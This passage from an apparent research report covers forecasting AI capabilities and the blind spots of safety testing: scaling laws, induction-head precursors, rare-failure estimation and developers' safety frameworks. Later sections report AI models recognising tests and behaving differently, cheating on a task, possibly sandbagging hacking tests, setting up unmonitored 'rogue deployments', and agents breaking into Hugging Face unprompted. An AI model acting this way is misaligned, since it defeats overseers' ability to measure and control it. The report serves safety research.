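With n fine-tuning examples, the take-off point is E(n) = k(log n)^c + E₀, where k, c and E₀ are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted the constants using saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, none of which scored above a trivial level, and checked the forecast on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They located the take-off point accurately on all four tasks.

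They removed the most advanced copies one after another to see how early the method worked. Each result below is the computing power of the first model to succeed divided by the computing power the forecast needed.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
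| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

None of these forecasts extends far enough to cover a model that uses ten times the computing power of the developer's last one. On the mathematics problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. Snell and colleagues also estimated that success on a hard programming test, on which the Llama 2 models scored almost nothing, would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this estimate because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

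OpenAI had already forecast some of a large model's abilities from models with a thousandth of its computing power, but the small models showed those abilities too. In 2024, forecasting when an ability would first appear was much harder than forecasting how it would grow.

### Giving hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) closes much of that gap by making tests easier by degrees. In one version, the model saw the first part of a worked solution. In another, it saw the whole solution with some words hidden at random. In a third, a stronger model influenced each word of its answer. Small models that failed without help began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly as the help increased.

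More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so a single curve could describe both. Leaving out the limits that van Adrichem and colleagues added at the top and bottom, it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ log C + b₂H + b₃))),

where C is computing power and H is the amount of help. They fitted the curve to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

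The best result was on the same kind of school mathematics problems, of which the largest model solved 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted that figure to within 3 percentage points using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models with a tenth of the largest model's computing power.

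Hints can also prevent false alarms. The ordinary method, applied to the two smallest models in one family, predicted a score of nearly 100% on competition mathematics for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Forecasts using the two simpler kinds of hint were better than the ordinary method's in 17 of 19 such comparisons.

The accuracy depended on training several copies of each small model. With only one copy of the model at most of the sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A large developer could train the extra copies, since small models take fairly little compute. The method also requires a checked worked solution to every problem, which is harder to provide. For hacking, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, though they have not tried the method on safety tests. A developer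 could do something similar for any danger that experts can describe in detail, but not for a harm that nobody has thought of, because there would be no worked solution to use.

### Progress that the score does not show

Within a single training run, researchers can examine a model's probabilities before it gets any answers right. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had a model read solutions written by a stronger one and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps.

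One study used the output probabilities of early copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on computing power. Loss gave the better forecast on three of the ten tests, and no single measure of the probabilities was best on every test. The tests were much easier than the ones developers use for dangerous abilities.

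Researchers can also look inside the model for the parts that an ability needs. The best-understood example is the induction head, a small circuit that continues a repeated pattern. If a story mentions "Ottoline Fenwick" and "Ottoline" appears again later, an induction head makes the model likely to predict "Fenwick" next, even if the name never appeared in training.

The circuit works in two steps. First, a previous-token head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Fenwick" is marked as following "Ottoline". When "Ottoline" appears again, the induction head searches for a word with that record, finds "Fenwick" and copies it. The previous-token head is therefore a precursor in a strict sense, because the induction head has nothing to search for without these records.

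*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Previous-token heads formed earlier. The original study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found that the shift did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. The models became better at predicting repeated sequences and worse at predicting a word that broke an earlier pattern, but the average loss partly concealed both effects.

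The set-up of the training run strongly affects when an induction head appears. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed in a simplified model that the time this takes grows with the square of the length of text the model reads at once, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. A rule of this kind gives the same time for every run with the same settings, but in practice the times differ.

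### Howe's experiments

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would appear in each training run. He trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting points. He counted the ability as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by a fixed amount in two consecutive checks. The models reached that point after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, each step being one update to the model's parameters.

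Howe raised an alarm as soon as the previous-token head passed a set strength. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point.

He compared this with a rule that raised an alarm when the training loss fell to the best threshold, chosen with hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. If Howe had reported only the correlation, the two rules would have looked equally good.

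He then used half of the runs to estimate a 300-step range in which the ability should appear after an alarm. In the other 15 runs, the ability always appeared within that range. He then fixed the rule and tested it on a wider model, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs, and on a new artificial language, where it was right in 9 of 10.

A detector that always raises an alarm would also catch every real case, so Howe tested the previous-token rule on 15 models that could not develop the ability. He trained ten on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to learn it from, and five with only one layer, too few to form the circuit. The rule raised no alarms.

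Howe suspected that this language had made the test too easy, since a previous-token head is of little use there without repetition. He designed another language, in which the previous word helped to predict the next one even when nothing repeated, and trained ten more models on it, again making sure that they could not develop the ability. The precursor formed in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm for every model.

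Howe solved this by raising an alarm only if the precursor was present and the model was beginning to benefit from repetition. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability could form, it got the order exactly right, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early benefit from repetition was not reliable alone either, because it set off premature alarms in two of those ten runs.

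When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, the gap between the precursor and the ability grew to 2.3 times its former length, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have been badly wrong. Over 80 runs, though, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the way to the ability. By this rule, an alarm on day 50 of training would put the ability at about day 60. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs.

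In total, the correct version of the alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs, in which the ability could not form. An actual false alarm rate of almost 9% would still produce no false alarms in 33 runs one time in 20. If 1 training run in 50 were dangerous, and the alarm caught every dangerous one, a 9% rate would mean that only about 19% of alarms were correct. For most alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be below about 2%. Showing a rate that low with the same confidence would take about 150 blocked runs without a false alarm, which is practical only with small models.

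Howe also looked at public models from three families, and the precursor appeared before the capability in all of them. But each public model is usually the only training run with its settings, and developers save copies far apart in training, so these models can't be used to measure how well the precursor predicts when the capability will appear.

He notes that his results cover only one named ability, in small models, with a mechanism that researchers already understood. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities, and a leading developer trains each large model only once. The method would be useful for an ability whose mechanism somebody has already worked out, but it cannot search for unknown abilities.

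### Tipping points

A more general method needs no knowledge of the mechanism. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer and colleagues (2009) explained that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. For example, a clear lake close to turning permanently murky takes longer to clear after each storm.

Suppose that a share r of any disturbance is left at the next measurement, and that random shocks of variance s² keep arriving. The system's variance is then

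variance = s² / (1 − r²).

When half of each shock remains at the next measurement, the variance of the measurements is 1.3 times that of the shocks. It is 5.3 times when 90% remains, and about 50 times when 99% remains. Successive measurements also become more alike, because each still contains most of the last shock. Rising variance and slower recovery together suggest that the system is losing stability.

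This works only if stability fades gradually. A large random shock can push a system out of a state that is still stable, with no slowing beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, examined an ice core that records sudden warmings during the last ice age. They did not find the signals that fading stability should produce, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. A sudden change from outside also gives no such signal. For example, the old model's fluctuations would not show that a developer was about to switch to a better training method.

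The theory also fits AI training loosely, because it describes a system at rest that slowly becomes unstable, while training changes a model continually. Some similar patterns do appear in training. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that, on problems a model suddenly learned to solve, the length of its solutions varied most around the time of the jump. This peak in variation can confirm a jump but gives little warning of it.

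*Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an earlier signal in a small image model. Within 25 steps of a change in the training settings, a measure based on the theory of such transitions distinguished the altered run from a normal one, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. The altered run then got better at grouping images. The signal showed that something was changing, but not whether it was for better or worse.

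A general signal of this type proved unreliable in Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. One measure of the model's internal state, which required no knowledge of the task, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms on fresh runs and turned out to be detecting mainly Howe's own changes to the training.

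### Do more indicators help?

Governments and companies could also monitor industry-wide indicators, such as how many firms are competing and how quickly ordinary products are catching up with the best. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) tested whether such indicators help predict technical advances in electronic components, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. The study tracked the best available value of properties such as memory speed, and counted an advance when that value improved by more than about 26% from the previous year with enough data.

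One study looked closely at 29 properties and found that 49 of 63 bursts of progress, or 77.8%, lasted a single year. Where data were available for the two years after an advance, the year of the advance accounted for 79% of the three-year gain on average. That share is partly a result of the method, because each three-year period starts with a large gain. But the findings suggest that someone who waits for progress to speed up before acting will often act after most of the improvement has happened.

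M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 properties using only earlier data. A simple model used four facts about each property's past, such as the time since its last advance. A larger model added 20 indicators of products, manufacturers and competition. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a year with an advance above a year without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The 20 indicators made the forecasts worse. The score fell by 0.042 on average, and it fell in 15 of 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it put the chance of an advance at about 35%, an advance followed only 10% of the time.

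Only 262 advances occurred in the test years, so a model with 24 inputs could easily fit coincidences. The records also lacked prices and sales, which might be better indicators. M'Hamdi and Jeong therefore did not show that advances are unpredictable, and electronic components may be a poor guide to AI. Still, anyone who proposes a long list of AI warning signs should first show that it predicts better than the past trend alone.

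### What an early-warning claim has to report

Howe argues that people should judge warning signs as they judge weather forecasts, by a record of predictions made in advance. His standard, with the comparison that M'Hamdi and Jeong's result calls for, requires a claim to report:

- the event it predicts, defined by a fixed criterion before the test
- how well it predicts the timing and how much lead time it gives, since a rule can do well on the first and give almost none of the second
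- how many real cases it misses
- how often it raises an alarm when the ability never appears, including in cases designed to look like the real thing
- a range for the predicted date, and how often the date falls within it
- how it compares with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend
- the results on new cases with the rule already fixed, and again after a change in the training method.

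Few of the forecasts meet this standard. Ruan and colleagues fixed their curves in advance and checked them on new models. Snell and colleagues gave ranges and measured how far ahead their method worked, but the ability eventually appeared in all four of their test tasks, so their results cannot show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues likewise left out of their main results any test on which every model in a family scored zero.

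Cases where the ability never appears are the hardest to obtain. Howe knew that an induction head needs repetition and a second layer, so he could create such cases by removing one or the other. For a dangerous ability, a developer could train small models without the relevant material and check that the alarm does not go off. But the developer would have to know which material is relevant, and so would already need to have the particular danger in mind.

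## When a capability is present but tests do not show it

A model can already have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests do not reveal. This is one kind of monitoring blind spot, which is any capability, behaviour or use that existing checks would miss. Testers may fail to get the model's best performance, or the test may be too easy to measure a stronger model. The model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, or misbehave too rarely to be caught in a few thousand trials. Staff may also be using a model before anyone outside the company has tested it.

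### Why a low score proves little

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

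In one hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. A developer who trusted the first result would have thought the model almost useless for this kind of attack. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what it could do with better prompts, tools or further training.

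Closing an elicitation gap can look like a capability jump. Barnett and Thiergart point out that many safety frameworks rely on a milder precursor ability appearing well before the dangerous one. Better software around a model could bring out both abilities at once, leaving no time between the warning and the danger.

When a model fails a test for an ability, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and how strong the evidence is depends on the testers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the testers would bring out the ability 90% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would bring it out only 30% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 41%. Nobody knows a given team's success rate, because no method shows when elicitation is complete. Testers could estimate it roughly by trying newer tools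 on older models and counting the abilities they had missed.

A capability that tests miss matters less for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out an ability. They can test a version without safeguards or train the model further on the dangerous task, which attackers can't do unless somebody steals or publishes the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could rule out misuse this way in principle, but they doubt that current tests are thorough enough. A model pursuing goals its developers did not intend is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

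### Models that outgrow their tests

Saturation kept Anthropic's hacking tests from showing the limit of Claude Mythos Preview's ability, and it also affected METR's time-horizon tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's first time-horizon estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set, which increased the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Three weeks after METR introduced the larger set, Claude Opus 4.6 was succeeding at more than 80% of its tasks.

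METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an upper bound of about 60, because few of its test tasks were longer than 12 hours. The horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to one half, and it is easy to locate if there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. With so few long tasks, many different curves fit the results almost equally well, and some do not fall to one half until 60 hours. A developer that had promised to act at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, could not have told from this result whether Opus 4.6 had reached it.

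Other evidence suggested that the model's true limit was high, at least for some work. Cotra noted that AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. These jobs would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than a simple reading of their time horizons would have predicted.

Opus 4.6 also saturated Anthropic's tests for the automation of AI research. To decide whether the model had reached the next threshold, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said it could not. Their opinion is useful because people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no test covers. But the opinion of 16 employees of the developer is weak evidence for a safety decision, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

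Harder tests are possible, but they take more work as models improve. METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, even if every attempt succeeded.

### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues based METR's November 2026 update on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some open-ended ones. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal gives, models' horizons grow about tenfold a year. If a test takes six months to build, they will have roughly tripled by the time it is ready.

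METR timed people on only a minority of the new tasks and mostly estimated how long the rest would take, which makes the horizons less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make them 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR therefore knows how fast models are improving better than it knows how capable they are now, but a threshold depends on their current capability. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

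Models did worse on tasks that require judgement, but they showed some progress. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff still found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing them, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at judgement tasks, because METR had only a few of them and a computer cannot check the answers.

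Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. One entry in METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard programming test. Naam found a similar gap inside companies. At a success rate of 80%, models could handle real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These results are good reasons not to expect AI to take over office work as fast as the charts suggest, but they are less reassuring about hacking, where a dangerous task can have as clear a goal as any test.

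### Three thousand trials without a failure

Some behaviours escape tests simply because they are rare. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^3,000. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the general rule is

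95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures daily. The real number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 100,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of public use.

Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use. If users make riskier requests than the testers did, the true rate could be above the limit. Agents make the problem worse, since they work for longer without supervision. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) predicts that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, there would be many failures even at odds of one in a billion.

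### Forecasting rare failures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each request's chance of getting such an answer, called its elicitation probability. This gives more information from a small test than recording only whether each request succeeded.

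Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. For the riskiest requests, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c / n^k,

where c and k are constants. They fit these constants to the ten riskiest requests in a small test, then use the formula to estimate the risk in a much larger number of requests.

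Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one request in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. According to the formula, it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Riskiest request in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
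| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no harmful behavior, but 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces it about one time in ten.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They tried these on two Claude models and on the versions of both from before post-training. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because that is much quicker than generating thousands of answers to each request.

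Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

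An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. A developer should still use these forecasts to decide where to investigate further, not as proof that a model is safe. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test requests came from the same source as the real ones and that attackers did not adapt. The largest number of uses they tested was less than a thousandth of 100 million a day.

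Later methods estimate the chance that one particular request will get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then about 2 in a million. A few hundred samples from the copy may be enough to estimate that rate, whereas testers would need millions from the original. But if the original can produce a harmful answer that never turns up in the copy's samples, the estimate will be too low.

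*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates cause false alarms and divert auditors from real problems, so a fair comparison of methods has to count both overestimates and underestimates.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In a November 2026 study, three researchers writing for METR had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

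Anthropic's figures also rose. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes them from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal state to examine transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was:

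| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Other developers' models recognise tests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. This does not show that Kimi K2.6 is more aware than Mythos 5.2, because the two laboratories measured different things.

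Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests examined how an agent responds to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

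Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

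A small outside experiment found the opposite pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises as tests will make it look more honest than it is.

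None of these figures measures hidden capability. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 does not mean that the model concealed an ability in 43% of cases, since the audit looked at its behaviour and the score doesn't show in which direction the awareness affected its choices. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The figures do show that developers can no longer assume a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere.

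Testers could look for hidden capability by comparing a model's scores on the same task with and without signs of a test. This is difficult for the most dangerous abilities because, while OpenAI has many records of agents encountering warnings during ordinary work, developers have no comparable records of ordinary users building weapons.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model might recognise a test of hacking skill and perform poorly so that its developer would choose security measures that were too weak. Further training on the task might bring out the model's real skill, but only if people can supply examples of good answers, which they cannot do for an attack that no human has thought of. METR found that models can distinguish capability tests from alignment tests. This makes it more feasible for a model to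 underperform selectively, but it is not evidence that any model does so. The very high hacking scores of 2026 are evidence that those models were not hiding most of their hacking skill.

### In use before outsiders can test it

Tests before release can come too late if staff are already using the model. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had wide access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents used inside these companies had the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing.

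People who rely on published measurements learn about new models later still. METR needs at least one or two weeks to estimate a time horizon and publishes the result only once the model is public. It also skips some models and warns readers that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones.

### Narrowing the blind spots

The most direct remedy is stronger elicitation. METR chooses suitable supporting software and checks after the main test whether the model had enough computing budget. Developers can go further by testing versions without safeguards and training them on the task. They also need to repeat important tests when better tools appear, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows. Even strong elicitation cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so a cautious developer would also act somewhat before a model reached the level it considered dangerous.

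Access to a company's internal data can fill some of the gaps that tests leave. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Companies have since begun to let some outside assessors work inside them, which should improve access but will not settle what ambiguous evidence means.

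Developers can also monitor models while people use them. OpenAI monitors training and internal use and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen write that the company is starting to track the gap between tests and real use. Real use lacks the artificial cues of a test, and it provides far more cases than any test. OpenAI can simulate real use before release by giving a model realistic requests, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations are less informative for rarer behaviours.

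Monitoring at this scale produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 million daily uses are seriously harmful, and a monitor catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would have to find the 10 real cases among about 100,000 alarms. A second, more careful filter would help, but some harm would be done before anyone checked. The monitor would also need a description of what to look for, which people can't write for a harm they haven't imagined.

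## Harms nobody has listed, and broad evaluations as a way to find them

Better elicitation and closer monitoring do little to reveal novel harms, meaning those that had no threat model, test or threshold before they appeared. A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. A harm can fall outside the existing threat models because it comes about by a new route, because it results from combining abilities that testers measured one at a time, or because nobody had thought of it.

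### A new route, a new combination and a new idea

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Developers had tested for hacking for years, but their threat models mostly assumed that a criminal or a hostile state would be using the model. A list of tests can still detect much of the danger in a case like this, because a test of hacking skill measures the skill no matter who ends up using it. The list helps less with choosing safeguards. For example, filters on customers' requests cannot stop an agent that is not working for a customer.

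A model might help to supply a weapon if it can both design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and get the order past manufacturers' screening. Each skill is less dangerous alone, because manufacturers could refuse to make the fragments, and getting a harmless order past screening does little damage. Separate tests of the two skills could therefore miss the risk. Anthropic tests them together, so a list can include a combination once somebody has thought of it, but the number of possible combinations is large. The EU's Code of Practice, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes as *Safety & Security Chapter*, names 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk, which make 91 pairs and 364 groups of three.

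Nobody can give a current AI example of a harm that nobody has thought of, so this example comes from chemistry. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants. Several earlier coolants were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A list of safety tests written in 1930 would not have included one for damage to the ozone layer.

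### How a threat model decides what gets tested

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example of how Meta derives a test from a feared outcome. The outcome is an automated takeover of a company network protected by best security practices. Meta then describes a scenario in which an attacker automates the whole operation, from getting in to stealing secrets or demanding a ransom, much faster or more cheaply than by hiring criminals. From this scenario, Meta identifies an ability that the attacker would need and that testers can measure, completing complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional.

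Each step narrows the search. Evaluators test only the abilities that appear in a scenario, and only in the form the scenario gives them. This can lead to poor tests even for a well-understood danger, as with the capture-the-flag challenges that Ghanem criticised.

Developers also have rules for which harms deserve a threat model. Stelling and colleagues found that one criterion in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks is that a risk should be measurable. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out the risk of AI acting or copying itself without human control, partly because studies of it often lack clear threat models. Such rules save staff time, but they also make a lack of research on a danger a reason not to look for it.

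### What developers promise to look for

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and so on up to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

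Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On identifying risks, OpenAI scored highest with 32%, and the median was 16%.

The frameworks scored much worse on finding previously unknown risks. Nine of the 12 scored 0%, and none scored above 10%. The closest any company came to a commitment was a remark like NVIDIA's that it may test for "emerging risks". A framework that took the best treatment of every criterion would score 54%. Companies could improve on most subjects by copying a rival, but there is almost nothing to copy on unknown risks.

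In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk, and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored does not include this promise.

The frameworks scored slightly better on looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50%, though nine others scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for updating its threat models with what it learns. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, and a harmful ability might appear well before that.

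All these scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. Anthropic described open-ended testing in research published in 2022, but it got no credit for that work because Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks. They also scored the version Anthropic used before February 2026, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores show that companies have not promised to look for unlisted risks, though some may be looking anyway. The missing promise still matters because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has said it will do.

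A safety framework that includes broad evaluations would not be hard to write. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer. Its contents list has separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and using what the testers find.

### What the EU code requires

The Code of Practice, on which METR based most of its template, names four risks that every company that signs it must assess:

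- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It also requires companies to look beyond these four. A company first lists other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider past incidents and near misses, what it has learned from monitoring released models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses the listed risks, considering factors such as how fast each harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, it decides which of them its model poses and writes scenarios for those.

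This is a duty to search, which most of the frameworks lack, but the company searches mainly by reading and thinking. The code requires open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", only as part of analysing a risk that the company has already identified. Testers studying one risk may discover another, but the duty does not require a company to test for dangers it has not thought of. When setting limits, a company must define measurable levels of risk for the four named risks, but it may use other criteria for unlisted ones if such levels are unsuitable.

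The experts who led the drafting saw a similar gap in government. When the code came out in July 2025, they wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a technical foresight unit to do it.

### Scales for general abilities

In a broad evaluation, testers survey what a model can do and then ask what harm could follow, whereas testers usually start from a harm and test for the abilities it needs.

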